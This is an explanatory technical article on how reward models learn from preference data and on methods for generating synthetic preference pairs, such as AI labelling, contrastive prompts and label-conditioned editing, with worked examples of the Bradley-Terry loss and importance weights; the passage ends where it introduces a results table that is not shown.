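# Preference-conditioned synthetic data for training multi-aspect reward models

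## Reward models and the limits of the preference data they learn from

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number meant to track how good people would judge the response to be. Developers of chat assistants use reward models to guide the training of the large language models that write the responses, because people cannot grade every response produced in training. A reward model learns from preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two responses, and a label that marks one response as better. Usually the responses come first, and a person supplies the label after reading them.

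In preference-conditioned generation, the developer picks the label first, and a language model then writes the second response to be better or worse than the first on stated aspects. An aspect is a named dimension of quality, such as helpfulness, factual accuracy, completeness or safety. The argument for this method is that human-labeled pairs are scarce, often unreliable, and seldom include the reason one response was preferred.

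### From a preference pair to a score

Preference pairs are used mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes RLHF in three stages. First, hired annotators compare two responses and mark the one they prefer. Second, a reward model learns to predict those marks. Third, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The last stage requires no human judgment, so the language model is also trained toward any errors the reward model learned from its pairs.

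A reward model can also help without further training of the language model. In best-of-N selection, the language model samples N responses to a prompt, and the system keeps the one the reward model scores highest.

The usual training rule comes from the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, spell out the assumption behind it: a response is worth its score r plus some random noise, and the judge picks whichever response comes out higher on the day. With noise of a particular shape (the Gumbel distribution), the chance that response A beats response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

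P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The sigmoid turns any gap into a probability between 0 and 1. Training then makes the recorded labels as probable as possible, which means minimising this loss over all pairs:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(better) − r(worse))

Suppose the reward model scores the better response 2.0 and the worse one 1.0. If the annotator labeled the pair correctly, the gap is 1.0, the model gives the recorded label a probability of 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the annotator clicked the wrong button, the scores are the same but the gap counts as −1.0, so the probability falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31.

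When a reward model rightly prefers one response in a pair, a wrong label changes it more than a correct label does, and the difference grows with the model's confidence. Training moves the gap between the two scores in proportion to the steepness of the loss, which equals one minus the probability that the model gave to the recorded label. At a gap of 1.0, the correct label pushes the gap up with a force of 0.27, and the reversed label pushes it down with a force of 0.73, about 2.7 times as hard. At a gap of 3.0, the ratio is 20 to 1.

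If a great many people labelled the same pair and one label in five was wrong, these forces would balance at a gap of log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, and the right response would still score higher. But many datasets hold one label per pair, and a large network can memorise the wrong ones. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, for reward models that learn from ratings of single responses. They split the expected loss into a part measured against the true preference and a part measured against the mistaken one, each weighted by its probability for that sample. Where mistakes are likely, the second part governs what the model learns. They also deliberately flipped one in five labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. Ordinary training then reached an R² of 0.64 on clean test data (1 would be perfect prediction), against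 0.77 for their own method, which leaves out samples whose labels clash with those of similar responses. Real annotators' mistakes may well not be random, as these flips were.

Researchers usually grade a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which it scores the preferred response higher. Guessing gives 50%. Errors in the test labels also affect the score, so if one label in ten is wrong, a perfect reward model gets 90%.

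### Cost and size

Trained human annotators are expensive, which is one reason researchers began to collect preferences from AI systems instead, according to Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025) in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*. Gârbacea (2026) writes in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that even well-resourced projects collect at most hundreds of thousands of human judgments, for models that then serve billions of users.

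Datasets in which several people judge each pair are far smaller. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, or about 40,000 judgments, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each.

Quality checks further reduce the amount of usable preference data, so a project on a fixed budget has to trade the number of pairs against their reliability. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a benchmark for reward models that handle several media, used a small group of PhD students as annotators and called the work resource-intensive. It discarded 38% of its samples, 23% because the criterion was too vague or too narrow and 15% because the annotators could not agree on a winner. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people like assistants to use what they remember about a user, dropped 151 of 972 judgments for incomplete answers, failed attention checks and other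 odd behaviour.

### Wrong labels and split votes

Label noise is the share of pairs whose recorded label differs from the one people would give. Pan and colleagues estimated a similar share for five public datasets, counting each prompt with a single response as one sample.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Samples | Flagged | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 118,251 | 1,702 | 1.44% |
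| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 1,013 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 97,816 | 5,957 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 125,334 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 169,809 | 47.77% |

These numbers are easy to overinterpret because they are automatic estimates that no human checked. Pan and colleagues ran Cleanlab, an open-source program that flags samples whose label conflicts with a classifier's prediction, and divided the number of flagged samples by the total. The high rates for HH-RLHF and SHP are likely due to the format of the data rather than annotator mistakes. Both datasets record which of two responses won. A mediocre answer beats a bad one and loses to a good one, so "won" or "lost" poorly describes a single answer even when the annotator judged perfectly. I would expect a method that looks at one response at a time to flag many correct labels in these datasets.

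The rows with low noise estimates also need care, because Cleanlab looks for labels that break a pattern, and a mistake that annotators make consistently is part of the pattern. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes one such mistake, annotators' preference for fluent wrong answers, in its list of common errors. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compared recorded labels with the scores of a specialised reward model and found frequent disagreement in two of the cleaner datasets, with the GPT-4 ratings in UltraFeedback and the averaged ratings in HelpSteer. The reward model could be the one in error. Nobody has a good noise figure for these datasets, and the range from 1% to 48% mostly reflects differences between datasets and problems with measurement.

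Asking several people about the same pair of responses shows directly how often they disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual votes in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. It counted a pair as diverging when annotators disagreed about which response was better, excluding pairs where everyone had called a tie or expressed only a slight preference. Annotators diverged on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Agreement corrected for chance (Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. The original release of HelpSteer2 had left out the samples with high disagreement, so it understated how much the annotators disagreed.

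Other projects report higher agreement. *TaP* (2025), a framework for generating preference data, reports that human annotators agreed on nearly 80% of 300 samples and compares this with agreement rates of 60% to 75%. Agreement depends a good deal on the prompts and on how different the two responses are, so no single rate applies to every dataset.

People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged 75 comparisons again after three days and picked the same response 68.0% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases where one annotator had rated nearly the same material twice. In PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with 21 language models, 19.9% of these repeats differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, the figure was 35.7%. One PRISM annotator rated the same exchange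 of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A PluriHarms annotator gave the maximum harm rating to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and zero to a rewording of it.

### Mistakes and differences of value

Annotators may disagree because one of them made a mistake or because they want different things. Extra labels help with mistakes but do little when preferences differ.

Collecting more votes per label reduces random errors but doesn't resolve real differences in preference. If annotators err independently 20% of the time, a majority of three is wrong about 10% of the time and a majority of five about 6%. In Gârbacea's example, however, 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with careful caveats. More votes only make it more certain that the label will favor direct answers, and that label is still wrong for the other 40%.

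Most of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues examined look like the second kind. They sorted the pairs on which annotators disagreed by cause, allowing several causes per pair. Different preferences about length or detail contributed to 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Prompts with more than one sensible reading contributed to 20% and 22%, and outright errors in a response, such as invented facts, contributed to 14% and 24%. Even in the cases with errors, annotators may have noticed the error and weighed it differently.

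*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee et al., 2026) asked 20 Malaysian participants whether each of three responses to a prompt was acceptable, with three participants per prompt. In 85 of 107 prompts (79%), a majority accepted at least two responses, so a procedure that keeps only one winner would treat at least one acceptable response as a loser. In one of the paper's examples, the country's independence can reasonably be dated to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaysia was formed with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. The study is small, it used prompts chosen for likely disagreement, and "acceptable" is a lower bar than "better", so 79% is not an estimate of how often ordinary preference labels are wrong.

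A third possibility, which Ghafouri and colleagues think the field neglects, is that the annotator has no real preference to report. They classified 44 cases in PRISM where an annotator gave very different ratings to identical exchanges, and attributed 25 of them to content, such as a greeting, that gives people little reason to hold a view. They also point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another. Two such annotators could each be consistent and still disagree, in which case better instructions would help more than extra votes.

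Unstable ratings can skew the overall result instead of canceling out. In PluriHarms, less consistent annotators rated prompts as less harmful, by an average of 13 points out of 100, and removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. PluriHarms acknowledges that it is still unknown whether removing them would produce a better reward model.

A Bradley-Terry model cannot distinguish these cases. Developers commonly reduce split votes to a single majority label, which removes the disagreement before training begins. They can instead keep the proportions and train on a "soft" label such as 0.6. But as Fang and colleagues note, the model can represent divided opinion only as a smaller gap between the two scores, and two equally mediocre responses would produce the same small gap. In practice the gap may not shrink much. When Zhang and colleagues tested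 a strong public reward model on MultiPref, it gave its favoured response an average probability of 0.84 on pairs where people agreed, and 0.76 on pairs that most annotators had called a tie.

### Thin coverage of topics and close calls

A few hundred thousand preference pairs cannot cover everything people ask. Gârbacea describes the annotators of current datasets as mostly English-speaking, Western and educated, and notes that reward models are especially uncertain about inputs far from their training data.

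Preference data also has thin coverage of response pairs that are close in quality, partly because researchers choose to exclude them. These pairs are hard to label consistently. In the three-day repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people stood by 73.9% of their "much better" verdicts but only 58.6% of their "slightly better" ones, which is not far above a coin toss, though the sample was small. The study then tested models only on the "much better" pairs, which is reasonable if the aim is a clean test. But if training sets are filtered the same way, a reward model is trained on many comparisons between good and bad responses and few between good and slightly better ones.

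As the language model improves during RLHF, its poor responses become rarer, and the reward model faces more close calls between decent ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* treats this problem, called distribution shift, as separate from noise and ambiguity. Distribution shift means that the responses in the training pairs differ from those the reward model must score in use, and cleaner labels on the old pairs do not reduce that difference.

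### Length and other features that travel with the preferred response

A reward model can learn to reward the wrong thing even from correct labels. If preferred responses tend to be longer, the model can predict labels fairly well by scoring responses on their length. A shortcut is a surface feature like this, which predicts the label in training but does not make a response better.

The best recent measurement of what people reward comes from *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026). They analysed 29,347 responses rated by 1,396 PRISM participants. They compared responses to the same prompt and adjusted for which language model wrote each one, so the result can't be explained solely by more capable models writing longer responses. A one-standard-deviation increase in length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher on the 100-point scale, the largest association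 of any feature they tested. Relevance to the prompt came next, at 3.69 points. Lists and headings were associated with ratings 1.93 points higher, and the language of refusals and disclaimers with ratings 2.14 points lower.

These are associations, and some of the effect of length must be justified, since longer answers often contain more information. A rule-based search of participants' written comments found that 24% of participants asked for longer or more detailed answers and 7% asked for shorter ones. The search missed most indirect requests, so the ratio between these percentages is more useful than the percentages themselves.

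Length predicts preference less strongly in some datasets. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the preferred response is longer in 55.25% of pairs in a preference mix for the OLMo 2 language model. A reward model that scored responses only by character count would have a pairwise accuracy of about 55% on that mix. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found a consistent but modest length effect in the human preferences it analysed, and concluded that length alone cannot separate chosen from rejected responses.

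A modest skew in preference data can become a large one in the reward model. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 examples from the Skywork collection, which underlies many open reward models. When only one of two responses had a given feature, people had chosen that response 54.4% of the time for technical jargon and 65.5% of the time for list-style formatting. The researchers then had a language model rewrite ordinary responses to exaggerate one feature while keeping the rest as constant as possible, and showed the results to people and to reward models trained on Skywork data. Across five features (length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness), the amount of the feature had a correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's choices.

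The skew in preference labels is evidently a poor guide to how badly a reward model will misjudge responses. In this test, reward models strongly favoured structured responses, such as those with bullet points, but so did people, and the two conflicted in only about 15% of cases. They conflicted in more than half of cases on jargon, where the skew in the training data was small.

More preference pairs of the same kind will not solve the problem, because many different reward functions fit the same preferences, however large the set, and a feature that merely accompanies quality can look just like one that constitutes it (reviewed in Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026, *Reward Bias Substitution*). Removing such a feature by hand is also risky. When Lamparth, Fein and colleagues penalised length while training a small language model, its responses became shorter but also overconfident and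 less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. To distinguish length from quality, a reward model needs pairs in which the longer response is not always the better one. Synthetic pairs can supply such examples, but they also contain features that a reward model can mistake for quality.

### What one overall label leaves out

MultiPref contains a prompt asking for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response lists some, while the other says that physical discipline is not an acceptable way to train an animal. The first does more of what the user asked, but the second is safer.

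Suppose, for illustration, that everyone who reads the two responses would rate them like this, out of five:

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Lists methods | 4 | 2 |
| Rejects physical discipline | 2 | 5 |

Suppose an annotator must choose between two responses, and the second is two points less helpful but three points safer. If the annotator chooses by a weighted sum of the two scores, a preference for the second response shows only that they give a point of safety more than two-thirds of the weight of a point of helpfulness. The label does not record that the first response was more helpful or that safety decided the choice, so a reward model trained on it could instead learn to favor short or firm answers.

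A second annotator with other priorities chooses the first response. The two labels contradict each other, although the annotators agree on every fact about the pair. No scores can satisfy both labels, and the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the two responses get equal scores. The loss on each label is then 0.69, the same as for a coin toss. If the annotators had recorded a verdict for each aspect, their labels would not have conflicted, whether the reward model learned a single score or several.

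Contradictions of this sort may also contribute to the shortcuts. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduces a family of reward models, reports that in early experiments, mixing pairs with opposite preferences tended to make reward models rely on spurious cues such as text format. Stating in advance what each preference was about improved language models' labels and made it possible to keep conflicting pairs apart. The human annotators of *Omni-Reward*, who also worked from a written criterion for each comparison, reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.70, another chance-corrected measure of agreement. That is well above the values for MultiPref and HelpSteer2, though the statistic and the tasks differ, and the project had discarded samples on which annotators reached no consensus.

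Some datasets do collect ratings by aspect. HelpSteer has separate ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Averaging them into one number loses this advantage, because any average implies a choice of weights. In the example above, a plain average gives the first response 3.0 and the second 3.5, so the safer response scores higher although nobody chose to favor safety.

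Ratings of separate aspects are also less independent than they look. Chen and colleagues found that people perceived longer responses as more factual and informative, but this perception had almost no relation to the density of names and numbers in a response, a rough proxy for factual content. Length may therefore influence annotators even when they rate only accuracy.

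## Three ways to decide which synthetic response is the better one

Developers can label synthetic preference pairs in three ways. In AI labelling, a language model writes two responses and a judge model picks the better one. A developer can instead arrange for one response to be better from the start, for example by requesting a helpful answer and an unhelpful one. Preference-conditioned generation starts with the label and generates text to match it.

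The choice affects how many labels are wrong. It also affects how closely the responses resemble those the reward model must later score.

### Write two responses, then ask a judge

AI labelling is better known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. Zhong and colleagues trace it to a 2022 paper whose reward model learned harmlessness from a language model's labels and helpfulness from people's. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes RLAIF as replacing the probability that people prefer response A with the probability that an AI judge prefers it. The rest of the training can stay the same.

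In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) give the judge a description of the task, the prompt and two numbered responses. They can also ask it to reason in writing before it answers. The soft label for the pair consists of the probabilities that the judge assigns to "1" and "2" as its next word.

Judges often favor a response because of its position, and smaller models do this more. Lee and colleagues therefore ask the judge twice, reversing the order of the responses the second time, and average the two answers. This corrects for position bias but not length bias, because changing the order doesn't change how long each response is. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) describes judges that prefer longer answers even when the quality is the same.

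AI judges are attractive mainly because they cost less than human annotators. *Verbosity Bias* puts one AI judgment at about $0.05, a fifteenth of the human price it cites, and Lee and colleagues estimate that AI labeling is more than ten times cheaper. An AI judge can also label any pair of responses, including two from the language model the developer wants to train.

Lee and colleagues found that Google's PaLM 2 Large, given the best instructions they tried, agreed with the human label on 78.0% of summary pairs, 69.1% of helpfulness pairs and 72.1% of harmlessness pairs. Human annotators agreed with one another on an estimated 73% to 77% of the summary data. This comparison somewhat favors the model, because its summary test included only pairs on which the annotator had been confident. Agreement on summaries fell to 73.8% with a smaller PaLM 2 model and to 62.7% with the smallest.

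The judge's accuracy also varies by category of prompt. *HRLAIF* (2024), which combines several kinds of AI labelling, reports strong agreement with people on some categories and notable failures on others. An average agreement rate can therefore hide a category in which the judge is usually wrong.

### Keep only the best and worst of a pool

One way to reduce labelling errors is to avoid pairs of similar quality. *West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024) starts with a judge trained on existing preference pairs. The language model writes N responses to each new prompt, usually 64 in the experiments, and the judge compares them in a tournament to find the best and the worst. Only those two become a new preference pair. The reward model then trains on equal numbers of original and new pairs.

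The size of the pool matters. With N = 2, the judge has to label every pair, including the ones it cannot tell apart. On a dataset of Reddit summaries, adding pairs labeled this way lowered the reward model's pairwise accuracy from 70.9% to 70.2%, while using the best and worst of 64 responses raised it to 72.5%. Choosing a good winner was not enough to improve accuracy, since pairing the best response with a random one lowered it to 69.5%.

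Pace and colleagues also prove that if the judge's stated probability is never more than ε away from the true one, then as N grows, the label is correct with probability at least 1 − 2ε. An error of at most 0.1 would guarantee 80% correct labels. The proof assumes that the language model can produce some pair that everyone would rank the same way, and that the error bound holds for every response, including odd ones that a flawed judge overrates. A search through 64 candidates may well find such responses. Pace and colleagues acknowledge this risk but saw no sign of it up to N = 64.

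They value the method partly because it is "on-policy", meaning that the responses come from the language model being trained. Taking extremes makes the responses less typical as N grows, but at N = 64 they were still far more probable under that model than the responses in the human-labelled data.

West-of-N still depends on its judge, and its gains were smaller when the judge was less accurate. NVIDIA used a related approach at scale. According to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), a general language model judged the early synthetic pairs, and a reward model trained on about 10,000 human-annotated examples from HelpSteer2 judged the later ones.

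### Take the label from the prompt or from the model

*RLCD*, short for reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023), picks the better response without a judge. It gives the language model two versions of each prompt, one describing the assistant as, for example, harmless and the other as harmful, and labels the response to the "harmless" version as better.

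They object that AI labelling often compares two responses to the same prompt that are about equally good or bad. In one of their examples, a user wants to spread an insulting claim about someone, and both responses to the same prompt help. The judge gave one of them a probability of 0.577 of being better, which is further from 0.5 than its probabilities for most pairs. When the responses came from contrasting prompts, one called the plan a bad idea and the other encouraged it.

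The two prompts should push the wanted quality in opposite directions and otherwise be as alike as possible, because the reward model could learn any other difference as a shortcut. Yang and colleagues therefore change only a few words, and for harmlessness they rotate among 16 pairs of phrases.

They checked the labels against a separate reward model trained on human preferences:

| Model that wrote the pairs | Quality | AI labels correct | Prompt labels correct |
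|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | Harmlessness | 44% | 54% |
| LLaMA-7B | Helpfulness | 56% | 68% |
| LLaMA-30B | Harmlessness | 46% | 60% |
| LLaMA-30B | Helpfulness | 66% | 74% |

Prompt labels did better in every row, but each method labelled its own pairs, and the contrasting prompts produce pairs that are easier to label. In another test, Yang and colleagues kept the responses fixed. They had the judge relabel the contrasting pairs, trained one language model on each set of labels, and asked GPT-4 to compare the results. With the 7B model as both writer and judge, GPT-4 preferred the results of the prompt labels in about 86% of comparisons for both harmlessness and helpfulness. With the 30B model, it preferred them in 55% of comparisons for harmlessness, 47% for helpfulness, and 36% for story outlines. The 7B model could write a contrast that it could not recognise afterward, but the 30B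 model mostly did not have this problem.

A simplified calculation in the same paper shows that contrasting prompts can make labels more accurate but leave fewer close pairs in the data. It assumes that each response's true quality is drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that the judge's estimate of it has a random error of the same size. The judge labels 75% of ordinary pairs correctly, but only 52.8% of close pairs, those whose qualities differ by at most 0.2. If contrasting prompts move the average qualities 3 points apart, the prompt label is right for about 98% of all pairs and 57.4% of close ones, but close pairs fall from about 11% of the data to about 1%.

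A difference of 3 points is also optimistic. The 68% accuracy in the table corresponds to a difference of about 0.7, at which prompt labels would be right for only about 52% of close pairs. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) argues that contrasting prompts do not guarantee a better "good" response, since the model may misunderstand the instruction or produce a poor sample by chance. Its method scores each pair again after generation.

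The label can also come from the choice of model. *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2023) presents ALMoST, which is based on the assumption that a larger model with more and better example conversations writes the better response. Five setups answer each prompt, from a 30-billion-parameter model with three carefully written examples down to a 7-billion-parameter model with one ordinary example. The order of the setups serves as the ranking of the responses.

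Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption often fails. They filter out responses with phrases such as "I don't know", most pairs in which the winning response is unusually short, and pairs that a reward model trained on StackExchange answers ranks in the opposite order. With these filters, their reward model reached 65.2% on human helpfulness preferences. Without the phrase and length filters, it reached 55.5%, below the 59.4% from always choosing the longer response. Much of the useful signal evidently came from the filters, one of which favors longer responses.

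Model size was also a weaker guide to response quality than the examples. GPT-4 compared several setups with Alpaca-7B, another assistant, 160 times each. The 7B model with carefully written examples won 52 of these comparisons, and the 30B model with ordinary examples won 39.

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, ranked responses by model size alone, marking every response from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model as better than the one from the 1.5-billion-parameter version. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs matched Tülu 3, a strong open model of the time, across 11 benchmarks. GPT-4o's judgments for Tülu 3 had cost roughly $10,000. Geng and colleagues trained the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model, so the result shows only that rough labels can be useful.

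A model can learn unintended habits from such labels. In one of their smaller experiments, they built pairs in which the better response had three bold section headings and the worse one had two. After training, the average number of bold sections per response rose from 5.9 to 81.1. A strong model and a weak one differ in many ways besides quality, and any consistent difference could have a similar effect.

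### Choose the label, then edit the response

*RMBoost* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, Google and Emory University, 2024) reverses the usual order by setting the preference label before the second response is written. A language model writes the first response. The developer then picks "more preferred" or "less preferred" and gives the model that label, the prompt, the first response and a list of aspects such as relevance, accuracy and completeness. The model writes a second response meant to be better or worse, according to the label, on some of those aspects. The pair takes the chosen label, though an AI judge can check it afterward.

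Shen and colleagues expect fewer errors for two reasons. Judges are especially likely to go wrong when they must weigh several aspects at once, as when one answer is more complete and the other more accurate. They also argue that language models are good at following a specific instruction such as "make this summary less accurate". The aspects also make the pairs more varied than a single contrast between helpful and unhelpful does. The method used about 30% more tokens than RLCD, mostly because the model must read the first response before writing the second.

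In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) develop another argument for editing. Two independent responses differ in many ways unrelated to quality, whereas an edited response should keep most of the irrelevant features constant. They edit responses only to improve them. Llama-3-8B-Instruct writes the first response, and GPT-4 Turbo revises it to be clearer, more correct and more engaging.

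D'Oosterlinck and colleagues built several datasets from the same 32,000 prompts and measured what percentage of the distinct tokens (words or pieces of words) in a pair of responses appeared in both. The overlap was 43% for edited pairs, 39% for two independent responses from Llama, and 24% when GPT-4 Turbo wrote a better response from scratch. They consider the edited pairs far better matched, but 43% is not much above 39%. A model asked to improve a text seems to rewrite much of it.

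### Synthetic pairs as re-weighted real pairs

Shen and colleagues support RMBoost with a mathematical argument that compares each kind of synthetic data with human-labelled data. Let x be the prompt, y1 and y2 the responses, and l the label. In human-labelled data, the two responses are independent samples from a language model, so the probability of a given example is

P*(x, y1, y2, l) = P(x) · P(y1 | x) · P(y2 | x) · P*(l | x, y1, y2)

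The last term is the chance that people would give this label to this pair. A synthetic dataset follows some other distribution, P_syn. Training on it minimises the average loss over P_syn, and dividing and multiplying by P* turns this into an average over real data:

average of loss over synthetic data = average of β · loss over real data, where β = P_syn / P*

Training on synthetic pairs therefore equals training on real pairs in which each example counts β times. An example that is three times as common in the synthetic data gets a weight of 3. If β were 1 for every example, the two datasets would train the same reward model. The further the weights are from 1, the more biased the training objective. (The identity requires that every synthetic example could also occur in real data.)

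**AI labelling.** The responses come from the same source as in real data, so their probabilities cancel and only the labels differ. Suppose the judge reverses the human verdict with probability q, and let p be the chance that people would give the recorded label. That label can arise because people would have given it and the judge kept it, or because people would have given the other one and the judge reversed it:

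β = [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q] / p = (1 − q) + q(1 − p)/p

If a judge reverses 20% of verdicts and 95% of people prefer response A, β is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.05/0.95, or about 0.81, when the recorded label favors A, and 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.95/0.05 = 4.6 when it favors B. For a label that only 1% of people would give, β is 20.6. Shen and colleagues conclude that wrong AI labels make the objective very biased.

A weight of 4.6 does less harm than its size suggests, because it applies to a rare event. People would favor B 5% of the time, and the synthetic data favors B 4.6 times as often, or 23% of the time. As with random annotator errors, this shrinks the ideal gap between the two scores, in this case from 2.9 to 1.2, but A still scores higher.

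The derivation assumes a constant error rate, but real judges' error rates vary. Suppose a judge biased toward longer responses gets 60% of verdicts wrong when the worse response is much longer. For these pairs, the weight on the wrong label is 11.8, and the data favors B 59% of the time. The reward model then learns the wrong order, and more data from the same judge reinforces the error.

**Contrasting prompts.** RLCD samples y1 with a positive instruction I₊ and y2 with a negative instruction I₋, so both response probabilities change:

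β = [P(y1 | x, I₊) / P(y1 | x)] · [P(y2 | x, I₋) / P(y2 | x)] · [P(l) / P*(l | x, y1, y2)]

**Editing to a chosen label.** RMBoost samples y1 in the ordinary way and changes only y2, which depends on the first response, the label and the editing instruction I:

β = [P(y2 | x, y1, l, I) / P(y2 | x)] · [P(l) / P*(l | x, y1, y2)]

Shen and colleagues then cancel the last bracket in both formulas, leaving only the response probabilities. RMBoost must keep one ratio near 1, while RLCD must keep two. Neither method appears to have any label noise.

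### Why the label term does not cancel

The cancellation depends on a common trick. For every pair (A, B) labeled "first is better", the developer adds the pair (B, A) labeled "second is better". Half of the labels are now "first is better", so P(l) is 0.5. Shen and colleagues say that P*(l | x, y1, y2) also becomes uniform.

That step is mistaken. Swapping balances the labels over the whole dataset, but P*(l | x, y1, y2) is the probability of a label for one particular pair, and people who prefer A still prefer it when it comes second. If 95% of people prefer A, the term is 0.95 for a label that favors A and 0.05 for a label that favors B, in either order. The bracket that was supposed to equal 1 is then 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53, for the label that favors A and 0.5/0.05, or 10, for the label that favors B.

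The value of 10 corresponds to a failed edit. The developer asked the language model for a response better than A, and it wrote B. Nearly everyone still prefers A, but the dataset records B as the winner. This is the same kind of error as a wrong AI label, and it makes β very large for the same reason. The derivation leaves out this error because it treats the chosen label as the true one, whereas for AI labelling it keeps the recorded and true labels separate and counts every mismatch.

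A fairer comparison splits β into two factors that apply to every method:

β = [P_syn(y1, y2 | x) / P*(y1, y2 | x)] · [P_syn(l | x, y1, y2) / P*(l | x, y1, y2)]

The left factor measures distribution shift, or how much more common this pair of responses is in the synthetic data than in real data. The right factor measures label noise. When a judge labels ordinary samples, the left factor is exactly 1, and the right one is the formula worked out above. Editing changes the left factor, and its right factor follows the same formula, with the rate of failed edits in place of the judge's error rate. For the pair on which 95% of people agree:

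| Share of labels that reverse the human verdict | Weight on the wrong label | Weight on the right label |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 | 0.91 |
| 20% | 4.6 | 0.81 |
| 30% | 6.4 | 0.72 |

These weights are the same whether the errors come from a judge or an editor. The part of the argument that still holds is that preference-conditioned generation introduces some distribution shift to reduce label noise. It can do better only if edits succeed more often than judges are right, and by enough to outweigh the shift. Shen and colleagues describe this trade-off in their informal explanation, although their formula sets the noise to zero.

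Wrong labels and distribution shift also do different kinds of harm. With enough data, a reward model flexible enough to match people's preferences everywhere would learn the same scores from any broad mix of correctly labelled pairs, but wrong labels would still distort its scores. Distribution shift matters because real reward models have limited data, which may not include the kind of response they will have to score.

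### How close the weights come to 1

Shen and colleagues used Gemini-Nano-1, a small Google model, to estimate β for RMBoost and RLCD. The median was closer to 1 for RMBoost, which suggests that its typical pair looks more like real data. On QA Feedback, a question-answering dataset, RMBoost's ratio of the winner's length to the loser's was also closer to the ratio in real data.

RMBoost's weights also covered a wider range, which Shen and colleagues take as a sign of diversity. By their own derivation, though, weights far from 1 are the source of bias, so the wider range offsets the advantage of the better median. The comparison did not include AI labelling, the method whose β they had criticised most. If they cancelled the label term before measuring, as in the derivation, the results could not have shown any failed edits.

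A weight near 1 is a doubtful goal for edited text. An edit repeats wording from the first response, which an independent sample would rarely do, and the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its words. If seeing the first response makes each of 100 words 10% more likely, the whole text becomes almost 14,000 times more likely (1.1^100). Yet D'Oosterlinck and colleagues want the two responses to be similar, because that isolates the difference in quality. Real preference data also contains shortcuts such as length, and a dataset with β equal to 1 throughout would reproduce them.

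The success rate of the edits is therefore more informative than β. When Shen and colleagues had an AI judge check RMBoost's pairs, the judge disagreed with about 25% of the labels, and in each case either the label or the judge could have been wrong. If the editor and the judge made independent errors at the same rate, each would be wrong about 15% of the time. The edits were therefore a better source of labels than the judge if the judge's error rate was above 15%, and a worse one if it was below.

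Lee and colleagues' judge disagreed with people on 22% to 31% of pairs, which would favor the edits, but those were pairs of ordinary samples, and a deliberately damaged response should be easier to spot. The editor's and the judge's errors are probably not independent, since a model that misunderstands an aspect may both edit and judge it badly. In Yang and colleagues' relabelling test, the advantage over the judge largely disappeared between a 7B and a 30B model. Current models are far stronger than either, so a developer would need to have people label a sample of edited pairs, then compare the editor's and the judge's error rates on it.

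## Generating a pair from a chosen label and chosen aspects

An edited pair has the right label only if the language model makes the requested change and people care about that change. Both depend on which aspects the developer defines, where they get the first response, whether they ask the model to make it better or worse, and which finished pairs they keep.

Shen and colleagues ran RMBoost on three tasks. QA Feedback contains questions with Wikipedia passages to answer them from, UltraFeedback contains general chat requests, and TLDR contains Reddit posts to summarise. To see which steps matter, they changed one at a time, trained a reward model (Gemini-Nano-1) on a mix of existing and synthetic pairs, and measured its pairwise accuracy:

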